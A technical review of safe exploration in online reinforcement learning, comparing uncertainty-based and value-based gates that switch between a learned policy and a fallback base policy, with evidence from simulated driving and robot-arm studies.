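# Safe exploration in online reinforcement learning with uncertainty gates and a fallback policy

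## Background: learning online from a policy that already works

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping those trials from harming the agent or anything around it. One approach starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already does the job tolerably well, called the base policy. A second policy, the learned policy, trains while the system is running. At each step, a gate compares an estimate of uncertainty with a threshold to decide whether the system executes the learned policy's action or falls back to the base policy's. Most experiments with this arrangement use robot arms, driving or simulated control tasks, and many of them count finished tasks, which does not measure harm.

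### States, actions, rewards and critics

At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a block. It takes an action *a*, such as a small movement of the gripper, and receives a reward *r*. In many such tasks the reward is 1 if the block is at its target and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, the sum of future rewards after each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

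A single reward at the end of a long movement gives little hint of which part of the movement earned it. Many methods therefore train a critic, a function that predicts the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. That prediction is the Q-value. It should satisfy the Bellman equation, which Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write as

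$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

where *s'* is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Training shrinks the gap between the two sides on recorded steps, while the policy shifts towards actions with high Q-values. Note that the critic's own prediction appears on the right-hand side as well. An error about one state therefore spreads to the states that lead to it.

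A replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). The learner samples from it at random to break up the correlation between consecutive steps. Learning from the buffer requires an off-policy method, which can improve the current policy using actions that a different policy chose. This matters particularly in gated systems because it lets the learned policy learn from steps on which the base policy was in control.

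A learner can also train offline, from a fixed dataset of someone else's experience, without acting in the environment. Its mistakes during training do no harm, but it cannot test its guesses about actions missing from the dataset. In online training, the learner acts and sees what happens, and its own policy determines what data it gets next. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a common combination, offline pretraining followed by online fine-tuning. Their reason for fine-tuning is that purely offline policies are often suboptimal and fail in states outside the dataset.

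### Why exploration does damage

An untrained learner can't predict the results of most actions, and it finds out by trying them. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would almost certainly crash if it explored by taking random actions. The danger is greatest at the start, when the learner knows least and its choices are closest to random.

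*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) also gives theoretical support for this worry. It considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected course of action yields more reward. If the true environment offers no way to keep getting near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. Practical systems rarely have such a strong guarantee of optimality, so the theorem doesn't imply that a robot arm will destroy itself. It does show that exploring enough to be sure of the optimum conflicts with staying intact. The paper proposes instead an agent that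 leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, performs at least as well as the mentor.

A good starting policy often doesn't remove the problem, because performance drops as soon as online training begins. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pretrained policies for a simulated kitchen task and then continued training them online without the old dataset. With two standard algorithms, the success rate immediately fell to nearly 0% and never recovered. With a third algorithm, designed for the move from offline to online training, performance dropped and recovered but struggled to get past its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop from which the policy can recover "unlearning" and a loss that is nearly impossible to repair "forgetting".

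They trace the collapse to the critic. Many offline methods deliberately assign low values to actions outside the dataset. Once online, the agent meets states and actions that differ a little from the old data, and there the Bellman targets include these overly pessimistic values. The underestimates spread to the new experience, the policy follows the distorted critic, and by the time the critic has recovered, the policy has lost its earlier skill. Their remedy is to let the frozen pretrained policy act alone for the first 5,000 steps and to start the learner with that data in its replay buffer. The handover happens after a fixed number of steps and uses no uncertainty estimate.

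Pretraining the critic more thoroughly may not help either. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found that on six simulated manipulation tasks, pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit over random initialization, and on several tasks it hurt. They argue that this happens because the pretrained critic estimates the value of following the base policy, while fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy it is moving toward. The mismatch persisted even when the base policy succeeded almost every time.

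The time it takes to recover from the drop in performance varies a lot. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median recovery time over 24 runs of simulated locomotion was 12,000 online steps, and the slowest run took 38,000 of its 100,000-step budget. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) describes a sharper case in which the performance of a simulated one-legged hopper fell drastically, later recovered, and was above its starting level by the end of a million steps.

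Li and colleagues turn the worst drop into a number, which they call stability:

$$\text{Stability} = \min_{n} J(\pi_n) - J^{*}_{\text{off}}$$

Here *J*(πₙ) is the expected return after *n* rounds of online training, and *J*\*<sub>off</sub> is the return of the pretrained policy or the average return in the dataset, whichever is higher. A value of zero means no loss. No fine-tuning recipe worked well in all 63 combinations of task, data and pretraining method. Recipes that stayed close to the pretrained policy mostly did better when that policy's return was higher than the dataset's average, and recipes that kept reusing the dataset mostly did better when it was lower.

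All of these numbers are returns or success rates in simulation. A fall to 0% on the kitchen task means the arm stopped finishing its jobs. The success rate doesn't measure whether the arm hit anything while trying.

### Base policies and residual corrections

Hand-written controllers are the oldest source of base policies. They can work very well when their assumptions hold but poorly when conditions differ even slightly. Silver and colleagues wrote a controller that pushes a block to a target on a simulated table. When they made the block more slippery than the controller assumed, the controller pushed it off the edge. A network can also learn a base policy by imitating human demonstrations, as in *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). Engineers can also train a policy in a simulator and move it to the real machine, or train one offline directly from logged data.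 *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses base policies from both simulators and offline data, and requires them to be conservative as well as competent.

The learned policy can replace the base policy's action outright, or it can correct it. A residual policy does the second. With π_b for the base policy and π_r for the residual policy, the executed action is the sum

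$$a = \pi_b(s) + \pi_r(s)$$

The learner can treat the base policy as part of the environment. The learner outputs a correction, and the environment responds to the sum of that correction and the base policy's action. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work unchanged, and the base policy can be any program, because training doesn't need to change its internals.

Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the residual network to zero, so that the summed policy starts out identical to the base policy. Training can still make the policy worse, because the residual at first learns from an untrained critic. They therefore train only the critic during a "burn-in" period and hold the policy fixed until the critic's error falls below a set value. Exploration can also disturb the policy, since the usual algorithms add random noise to the correction from the first step. Even a gate doesn't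 necessarily prevent an early drop in performance. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) apply the residual only where an uncertainty estimate is high, but they still report an initial fall in success rate on simulated manipulation tasks while the residual policy explores.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone who takes a new bus route for the first time doesn't know how long the ride will take. After a month of rides, they know it takes about 25 minutes. Their initial uncertainty was epistemic, which means it came from a lack of data and could shrink with experience. Tomorrow's ride may still take 22 minutes or 31, depending on traffic lights and passengers. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and more rides won't remove it.

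Wendl and colleagues keep the two apart in their model of the environment. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t$$

Uncertainty about *f* is epistemic, and their algorithm estimates it separately from the noise ω. If the estimate included the noise, a gate would keep treating a state with unpredictable outcomes as unfamiliar, however often the agent had visited it.

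### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as maximizing reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. The definition doesn't specify what the constraints are about, and "safe" learning means at least three different things across papers. We can illustrate them with a robot that loads dishwashers and earns reward for each dish it puts in the rack.

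*Performance safety* means that the robot never does much worse at its task than the base policy would have done. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, state it for a task that repeats in episodes. With high probability, after every number of episodes *k*,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \ge (1-\alpha)\, k\, V^{\pi_b}$$

where *V* is the expected return of one episode, π_j is the policy used in episode *j*, and α is the fraction of performance that the user is willing to give up. The sum is cumulative. If the base policy earns 100 per episode and α is 0.1, nine episodes under the base policy build up enough credit for a tenth with an expected return of zero. Nothing in the condition mentions broken plates.

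*Budget safety* does count the plates. The designer defines a cost *c* separate from the reward, and the expected accumulated cost must stay within a cost budget *d*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process. A robot that loads faster but breaks more can pass the performance test and still exceed its damage budget. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes the constrained formulation as restricting the final policy, whereas performance safety restricts the learning process. Wendl and colleagues require the budget to hold in every training episode, which is much harder. Either way, the budget limits only the expected damage, so a policy can satisfy it and still risk a rare, severe accident.

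*Recoverability* means that no irreversible disaster occurs. The robot may drop a plate, but it must not wreck its own arm or flood the kitchen. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most exploration theory assumes an ergodic environment, where every state is reachable from every other, so "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, whenever someone stops it, some return policy can bring the system back to its home state with probability at least δ. The same return policy must work in every version of the world that the agent still considers possible, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in. They also show that no list of safe states and actions can replace this definition, because the same action in the same state can belong to both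 a safe policy and an unsafe one.

The meanings of safety interact when a system falls back to its base policy. Garcelon and colleagues point out that exploration may take the agent to a state that the base policy would never have reached by itself, and that even the base policy may struggle to restore good performance from there. If the state is bad enough, the agent can't recover at all.

### Origins in control engineering and robotics

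Control engineers had a switch of this kind long before deep learning. In a 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008) took as the starting point of a dissertation, Lui Sha described Simplex, an architecture that alternates between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller. Engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and later to contain learned components. It has three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, and a monitor that chooses between them. The safe controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe only if it takes over in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which combines the design with reinforcement learning, gives the example of a rover whose backup is full braking. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration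 *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the backup prevents a collision only if braking starts while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. Engineers disagree about how much of such a system needs proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that relies on verifying the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup.

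Residual reinforcement learning was introduced in robotics in 2018, by Silver and colleagues and in concurrent work on a physical robot arm by Johannink, Bahl and colleagues. The second paper, *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, tested the method on inserting a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. When the standing blocks were aligned, the hand-written controller and the residual version each succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. When they were misaligned, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20, and the residual version in 15 of 20 after less than three hours of training. The aim was to improve the controller, and the base policy was used because it was helpful, without being certified safe. Many gated learners use the same kind of base policy. Dodeja and colleagues trained some of theirs on deliberately noisy human demonstrations to make the task harder. Falling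 back to such a policy therefore returns control to a policy that is usually competent but hasn't been shown to be safe.

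## Rules for choosing which policy acts

A gate can choose between the learned policy and the base policy based on the learned policy's uncertainty (the learner-confidence rule), the base policy's uncertainty (the base-confidence rule), or which policy's proposed action has the higher predicted value (the value-comparison rule). The first two rules both compare an uncertainty estimate with a threshold, but they can select different policies in the same state.

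### Falling back when the learned policy is uncertain

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, built a learner-confidence gate for a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. They trained ten networks to predict the Q-values of ten possible actions, such as changing lanes or braking. Their uncertainty estimate, *c*(*s*, *a*), is the standard deviation of the ten predictions divided by their mean. The truck takes the action

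$$a = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s,a) < c_{\text{safe}}$$

where *K* is the number of networks and *c*<sub>safe</sub> is the threshold. In other words, the gate first rules out every action on which the networks disagree too much, and then picks the best of the rest. If nothing is left, the truck falls back to staying in its lane and braking hard.

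This rule was tested in situations that never came up in training. In one, a stationary vehicle blocks the truck's lane and slower traffic fills the next one. The average prediction was still highest for keeping speed, which would have caused a crash. But the networks' disagreement rose above the threshold as soon as the obstacle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time. A standard agent with a single network braked too late. In another situation, a car approaches from behind at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle ahead gives the truck a reason to overtake. The average prediction was again highest for the dangerous action, changing lanes, but the networks' estimates of its value differed too much. Their estimates for braking gently in the lane were close enough, so the truck did that without needing the fallback, and overtook once the car had passed.

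Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same rule to simulated intersections. The fully trained agent still crashed occasionally in traffic like that of its training, but with the gate on, it had no collisions in those test episodes. They then raised the other vehicles' speeds from the 8 to 12 m/s used in training to as much as 20 m/s. The gate prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the fallback (giving way, with stronger braking allowed) was used in more episodes as speeds rose.

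Collisions are a direct measure of harm, so this is some of the more relevant evidence for safety. However, both driving studies switched the gate on only after training, so the results don't show how well the rule protects a system that is still learning. The fallback was also a fixed manoeuvre, hard braking. This is a sensible response to most unfamiliar traffic, but the car can't complete its journey that way, and many tasks have no equivalent of braking.

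### Correcting the base policy only where it is uncertain

In their 2025 work on residual learning, Dodeja and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the base policy instead. With *a*<sub>b</sub> for the base action, *a*<sub>r</sub> for the residual policy's correction, *u*<sub>b</sub>(*s*) for the base policy's uncertainty and τ for the threshold, the gate executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_b & \text{if } u_b(s) < \tau \\ a_b + a_r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

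The gate is meant to make exploration more efficient. An ordinary residual policy tries corrections everywhere, including in states that the base policy already handles well, which uses up experience and can spoil movements that worked. The gate allows corrections only where uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so exploration is concentrated where the base policy probably needs help. The uncertainty estimate is either the distance to the base policy's training data or the disagreement among several base policies. The threshold decays during training, so the correction eventually applies almost everywhere.

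### Four states that separate the two rules

Suppose a dishwasher-loading robot has a base policy trained on demonstrations with plates and mugs, and a learned policy that has since practised with plates and bowls. Neither policy has handled a wine glass. The table shows which policy's action each rule executes. A "learned" action either replaces the base action or corrects it.

| Object in the gripper | Base policy | Learned policy | Learner-confidence rule | Base-confidence rule |
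|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | confident | confident | learned | base |
| Mug | confident | uncertain | base | base |
| Bowl | uncertain | confident | learned | learned |
| Wine glass | uncertain | uncertain | base | learned |

The rules select the same policy for mugs and bowls but different policies for plates and wine glasses. For plates, the main drawback of the base-confidence rule is lost improvement. The learned policy may have found a faster way to place a plate, but the rule blocks it until the threshold has decayed far enough.

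With wine glasses, the difference between the two rules matters for safety. The base-confidence rule gives influence to a learned policy that has no experience of the object. This is a good place to experiment if a failed attempt can simply be retried, since the base policy would probably fail there too, but not if failure breaks the glass. The learner-confidence rule returns control to the base policy, but training on plates and mugs gives that policy no sound basis for handling a glass. Falling back therefore helps only if the base policy does something harmless in unfamiliar states, such as braking a truck.

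The two gates differ most at the start of training, when the learned policy hasn't practised on any object and every object is therefore like either the mug or the wine glass. A strict learner-confidence gate then executes the base action every time, so the learned policy gets no data on the effects of its own actions. A base-confidence gate lets the untrained policy act, but only on objects about which both policies are uncertain.

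### How the base-confidence rule performed

Dodeja and colleagues tested their rule on simulated robot arms. Three tasks came from the Robosuite simulator: lifting a block, moving a can to another table, and fitting a square nut onto a square bolt. The fourth, Franka Kitchen, requires the arm to complete four subgoals with different kitchen objects. All rewards were sparse, meaning the robot earned them only for completing a task or subgoal. The team trained each method with 5 random seeds and evaluated it over 20 runs. They used two types of base policy trained by imitation, Gaussian mixture networks and diffusion policies, both of which can output different actions in the same state.

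The comparison methods differed in how they used the base policy:

- DPPO fine-tunes a diffusion policy directly.
- Imitation Bootstrapped RL (IBRL) trains a new policy and executes whichever policy's action has the higher Q-value. A variant replaces the new policy with a residual one.
- Policy Decorator mixes base and residual actions at random, uses the residual more as training proceeds, and limits the size of the correction.
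- Plain residual learning applies the correction in every state.

With Gaussian mixture base policies, the gated method using distance to data did best on all three Robosuite tasks, although IBRL came close on block lifting. Plain residual learning, which had the same modified critic and lacked only the gate, improved on the base policy only for block lifting. With diffusion base policies, the gated method did best on the kitchen and can tasks and about as well as DPPO on the square nut. DPPO improved more slowly but steadily, whereas the gated method's success first dipped, as described earlier.

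Another test replaced exact object positions with camera images in the can task. Plain residual learning fell to 0% success after its first online steps and later recovered. One gated version, which improved an ensemble of base policies, started strong and had no early dip. Dodeja and colleagues think the ensemble probably made it robust, so the gate may explain only part of the difference.

The team also tested the two base policies on a real robot that had to move a can, each with and without its trained residual. Each of the four policies had 10 trials, scored by whether the arm touched, grasped and placed the can. The policies with a residual kept nearly all of their simulated performance, while the base policies alone performed poorly. All the learning had happened in simulation, so the gate never controlled exploration on physical hardware. None of these experiments measured harm, since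 the scores count only completed tasks and stages.

The rule also depends on the base policy being right when its uncertainty is low. Dodeja and colleagues state this assumption and show a case where it fails. Two other kitchen datasets contain undirected demonstrations, in which the operator wasn't working towards the full task. A policy trained on them can be in a very familiar state and still have learned nothing useful to do there. With distance to data as the uncertainty estimate, the gated method couldn't beat the base policy on either dataset. Ensemble disagreement worked better, presumably because base policies trained on undirected demonstrations predict different next actions even in familiar states.

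Another way around the assumption is to let a person notice when the base policy goes wrong. The method in *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) executes

$$a_t = a_t^B + g_t\, r_t, \qquad g_t \in \{0,1\}$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>B</sup> is the base action, *r*<sub>t</sub> is the correction and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gate. A human watches the robot and nudges the arm with a handheld controller when needed. The moment when the nudging begins indicates that the base policy is becoming unreliable, and the direction of the nudges limits which corrections the learner may try. A base policy that is confidently wrong can still trigger this gate, provided that the human saw similar failures.

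### Choosing the action with the higher predicted value

Uncertainty is only a proxy for what we want to know, which is whether the learned policy's action would turn out better. A critic can estimate this directly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, use a critic with ten output heads and average them into a single prediction, Q̄. Their system, FIND, executes the corrected action only if its predicted value beats the base action's by more than a margin δ:

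$$a = \begin{cases} a_b + a_r & \text{if } \bar{Q}(s, a_b + a_r) - \bar{Q}(s, a_b) > \delta \\ a_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

We can't add a fixed column for this rule to the dishwasher table, because confidence alone doesn't determine which policy it chooses. It may choose either policy for the plate or the wine glass, and its choice for the wine glass may have no good basis. The choice depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic usually has less evidence about the learned policy's new actions than about the base policy's familiar ones.

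The margin makes the gate less likely to choose a worse action, but it also blocks some better ones. Suppose the base action is worth 0.6 and the critic estimates this exactly. The learned policy's action is worth 0.4, and the critic's error about it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without a margin, the gate chooses the worse action whenever the error exceeds 0.2, which happens about 25% of the time. With a margin of 0.2, the error must exceed 0.4, and the probability falls to about 9%. If the learned policy's action is instead worth 0.7, the gate accepts it 63% of the time without the margin and 37% with it.

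The critic's errors are worst at the start of training. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) explains how this undermines IBRL, which starts from a random critic. The new policy proposes arbitrary actions, the untrained critic assigns some of them high values by accident, and the gate executes them. IBRL counters this by filling the replay buffer with demonstrations, so the critic learns to prefer the demonstrated actions. Without the demonstrations, IBRL had almost no success on the simulated lifting, can and square-nut tasks, even though its base policies succeeded in about 60% of attempts.

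Their own method, Q2RL, gives the base policy a critic of its own before the learned policy starts to act. The base policy first performs the task alone, typically for 50 to 100 episodes, and a network learns from the returns to predict *V*<sub>b</sub>(*s*), the average value of being in state *s* under that policy. The value of a particular action is then

$$\hat{Q}_b(s,a) = V_b(s) + \alpha \log \pi_b(a \mid s) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}[\pi_b(\cdot \mid s)]$$

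Here π<sub>b</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability the base policy gives action *a*, and α is a constant, equal to 1 in the experiments. The entropy, ℋ, is the average of −log π<sub>b</sub> over the base policy's own actions. The last two terms therefore cancel for an action of average log-probability, and its value is *V*<sub>b</sub>(*s*). More probable actions have higher values. The formula follows from the assumption that the human demonstrators chose better actions exponentially more often.

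This again assumes, in some form, that confidence means correctness, since an action scores well if the base policy is likely to take it. But the assumption is less harmful here because *V*<sub>b</sub> comes from actual results. If the base policy confidently fails in some state, it receives a low value there, and the learned policy gets a chance to act. In tests with base policies that violated the assumption, success dropped at first and then recovered during online training.

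Q2RL then keeps two critics. A frozen copy of Q̂<sub>b</sub> scores the base action, and a second critic, *Q*<sub>RL</sub>, keeps training and scores the learned policy's action:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_b & \text{if } \hat{Q}_b(s,a_b) > Q_{RL}(s,a_{RL}) \\ a_{RL} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The gate compares the two scores without a margin. Freezing the critic that scores the base action protects that score from errors that arise during online training. Performance fell when the team scored both actions with the same trainable critic. Starting the trainable critic from random values made little difference as long as the gate used both critics, which fits Dong and colleagues' finding that pretraining a critic often brings little benefit. However, the frozen critic predicts the return from continuing with the base policy, while the trainable one predicts the return from continuing with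 the learned policy. As the learned policy improves, its score rises even in states where the immediate base action is just as good, so control should shift towards the learned policy.

The team trained Q2RL directly on a real robot arm for one to two and a half hours per task. The table gives success rates over 20 trials for the best version saved during training.

| Task | Base policy | IBRL with demonstrations | Q2RL |
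|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a plumbing pipe | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Collecting parts from rearranged bins | 35% | 0% | 70% |

The trained system often divided the work sensibly between the two policies. In the pipe task, it used the base policy to grasp the pipe and roughly align it, then switched to the learned policy for the tight insertion. Results in simulation were more mixed. When both methods had demonstrations in the replay buffer, IBRL finished at 94% on the square-nut task and Q2RL at 81%, although IBRL started near zero and Q2RL started close to the level of the base policy.

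Dodeja and colleagues also report that during training on peg insertion with IBRL, the robot twice pressed its arm against the board so hard that it shut down with a fault. This didn't happen with Q2RL. They credit the gate, the critic's initialization, and a training penalty for straying from the base policy's behaviour. Two incidents are too few to establish a difference in rates, and the experiment can't separate the gate's effect from the penalty's. The robot also had fixed limits on its position and the size of each movement, whichever policy was acting.

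On a simulated door-opening task, the warm-start method of Zhou and colleagues reached 100% success and Q2RL reached 87%. Success rates can be misleading, however, and recordings showed that the warm-start policy had learned to exploit the simulator with movements that wouldn't be feasible on a real robot.

### When the critic stops learning about the learned policy

A value-comparison gate determines which actions the critic is trained on, so the critic's underestimates of the learned policy's actions last longer than its overestimates. If the critic overrates an action, the gate executes it, and the poor result corrects the estimate, though only after at least one bad action. If the critic underrates an action, the gate doesn't execute it, so there is no result to correct the estimate.

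*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) calls the second problem a critic blind spot. In states where the selection rule keeps choosing the base policy, the replay buffer fills with base actions, so the critic's predictions about the learned policy's actions go untested. The learned policy still trains on those predictions, so its predicted value may rise without its actual performance improving.

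They compared several ways of using a base policy on four simulated control tasks, with the same underlying learning algorithm and 50 or 100 random seeds per method. No method did best on every task. On a four-tank regulation task, the base controller already achieved 98% of the return that an agent reached by learning from scratch. IBRL scored 239.4 there, slightly worse than the 243.1 of learning from scratch. On an aircraft task in which a bad enough mistake ends in a crash, IBRL scored 9,536 while learning from scratch scored −6,099. So the blind spot seems to do little harm where the base policy is already close to what learning can achieve, and the value-comparison rule can improve returns greatly where unaided learning fails.

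Berthelot and colleagues propose a gate that makes two changes. It scores actions pessimistically, taking the lowest prediction in an ensemble of critics and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement:

$$\check{Q}(s,a) = \min_n Q_n(s,a) - \kappa\left(\max_n Q_n(s,a) - \min_n Q_n(s,a)\right)$$

where κ sets the size of the penalty. It then chooses at random, executing the base action with probability

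$$p(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\check{Q}(s,a_b) - \check{Q}(s,a_{\pi})}{T}\right)$$

Here *a*<sub>π</sub> is the learned policy's action, σ is the logistic function (which turns any number into a probability), and *T* sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the scores are equal, each policy acts half the time. Because *p* is never exactly 1, the critic still gets some evidence about the learned policy's actions everywhere.

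The new gate scored 242.7 on the tanks, slightly better than IBRL, and 9,409 on the aircraft task, slightly worse. When the team tested the two changes separately, pessimistic scoring helped considerably more than random choice. This is good for safety, because random choice sometimes executes the learned policy's action even when the critic assigns it a lower value. All of these scores are returns. A crash lowers the return in the aircraft task, but the comparison doesn't count crashes separately.

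### A value gate on a large robot model

Fang and colleagues tested FIND with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned the model on 400 human demonstrations and froze it as the base policy. A small residual policy, starting from zero, learned corrections of limited size.

The robot practised eight real tabletop tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. A separate vision-language model identified which tasks were possible from the state of the table and classified each attempt afterwards as a success or failure. The system favoured tasks with low recent success rates. This setup let the robot keep practising without a person resetting the table after every attempt.

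Average success over five independent runs rose from 55% to 71.9%, with humans judging 20 attempts per task in each run. The policy improved markedly less when the team removed the gate and applied the correction at every step. The learning curves show that it also improved markedly less without the preference for weak tasks. Both components therefore contribute to the gain of 16.9 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the gate.

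These percentages also measure task success. The closest thing to a record of harm is from one six-hour run, in which people had to intervene 30 times over 456 episodes. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward position in 21 cases, got objects stuck together in 7, and left an object out of reach in 2. These are mild failures of recoverability, since the robot couldn't restore a usable scene by itself. Fang and colleagues attribute them mainly to configurations that the training data covered poorly, where the base policy had little ability to recover. Falling back to the base policy would probably not have helped much in those cases.

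### Which policy acts when the evidence is unclear

FIND executes the base action unless the critic predicts a sufficient benefit from the correction. *SPAARS* (Swaminathan and Hazra, 2026) uses a stricter rule to choose between two policies. The constrained policy can only choose actions that resemble those in a demonstration dataset, while the second policy can choose any action. The second policy acts only if its predicted value is higher by a margin and the critics agree sufficiently with one another; otherwise, the constrained policy acts. Swaminathan and Hazra describe behaviour close to the demonstrations as safe by construction, but this holds only as far as the demonstrations are themselves safe and cover the situation at hand. Their experiments measure returns rather than safety.

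Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CereVLA*, choose the opposite default. Their gate keeps the correction unless two separate predictors both expect it to make things worse:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_b & \text{if } q_1 < \tau_1,\ \ q_5 < \tau_5 \ \text{ and }\ \lVert \Delta \hat{r} \rVert \ge \delta \\ a_b + a_r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score *q*<sub>1</sub> is the predicted benefit of the correction one step ahead, for example how much closer it brings the gripper to an object. The score *q*<sub>5</sub> comes from a classifier trained to recognize corrections that help or hurt over five steps. The last condition requires the two actions to have noticeably different predicted effects. The corrections come from supervised training on expert demonstrations, so the gate applies to a learned policy, but not one trained by online reinforcement learning.

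The system uses the fallback less often if both predictors must reject a correction. In a simulated test, the one-step predictor alone rejected 80% of the harmful corrections but kept only 75% of the beneficial ones. Together, the two predictors kept all of the beneficial corrections but rejected only 53% of the harmful ones. Zeng and colleagues chose this trade-off to preserve useful corrections. It suits a task where a bad correction wastes a few seconds, but it is hard to justify where one can break something, because almost half of the harmful corrections get through.

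When a real robot arm had to put an orange in a basket, the base policy succeeded in 57.5% of 40 trials, the corrected policy without the gate in 82.5%, and the gated policy in 90%. The gate improved the result by only three trials out of 40, and the trials were collected in separate batches, so chance could easily explain the difference. The simulated evidence is stronger. On one set of ten tasks with a weak base policy, ungated corrections changed 13.25% of all episodes from failure to success and 13% from success to failure. With the gate, the figures were 15.5% and 6.75%. Zeng and colleagues call the second figure "harm". It measures lost successes, so it is a useful check on performance safety, but it doesn't include physical damage.

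Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, do without an automatic gate. A human operator decides when to take over from the robot, and the recorded corrections then limit what the learned policy may do. A model predicts the action that the human would choose, *â*<sub>i</sub>, for each dimension *i* of the movement, together with the spread σ<sub>i</sub> of the human's corrections in that dimension. Training steers the learned policy's action *a* towards satisfying

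$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where *D* is the number of dimensions and ε is a fixed limit. If people always correct a joint in the same way, its σ is small and the learned policy has to stay close to the human's choice. If their corrections vary, it has more freedom. In a task of plugging in a phone charger, the spread differed by a factor of about three between the joints of one arm. An ordinary gate can't make such distinctions, since it accepts or rejects the whole action.

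The method's average success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task was 91.2%, compared with 38.8% for the base policy. A version with one common limit for all dimensions did equally well on the phone charger task but much worse at hanging up a soft snack package, which the base policy never managed. The method relied heavily on human operators, who controlled the robot for an average of 30.5% of training steps, and for 65.3% when it was learning to align a piece of cloth.

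This method also measures a different kind of uncertainty from the one the other gates try to detect. It measures variation in human corrections, which is closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty. A small predicted spread can mean that people reliably agree, or that the model was trained on very few corrections in similar states. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

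## Measuring uncertainty by disagreement in an ensemble

The learner-confidence and base-confidence rules both require a numerical estimate of epistemic uncertainty. One way to get it is to train an ensemble of several models, called members, for the same task and measure how far apart their predictions are.

### Why members disagree where data is scarce

A neural network starts from random weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. Many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well. Their outputs must be nearly the same in states with many examples, but in states with few, training does little to remove the differences that the random starting weights created. Training each ensemble member on a different subset of the data increases these differences, because only some members then train on any given rare example.

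*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) trained networks to predict whether a given heading would lead to a collision. In one small test, the training data had obstacles only on the agent's right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, many predictions were wrong, but the estimated uncertainty was high for headings towards it. A controller could therefore avoid those headings without knowing which predictions were correct.

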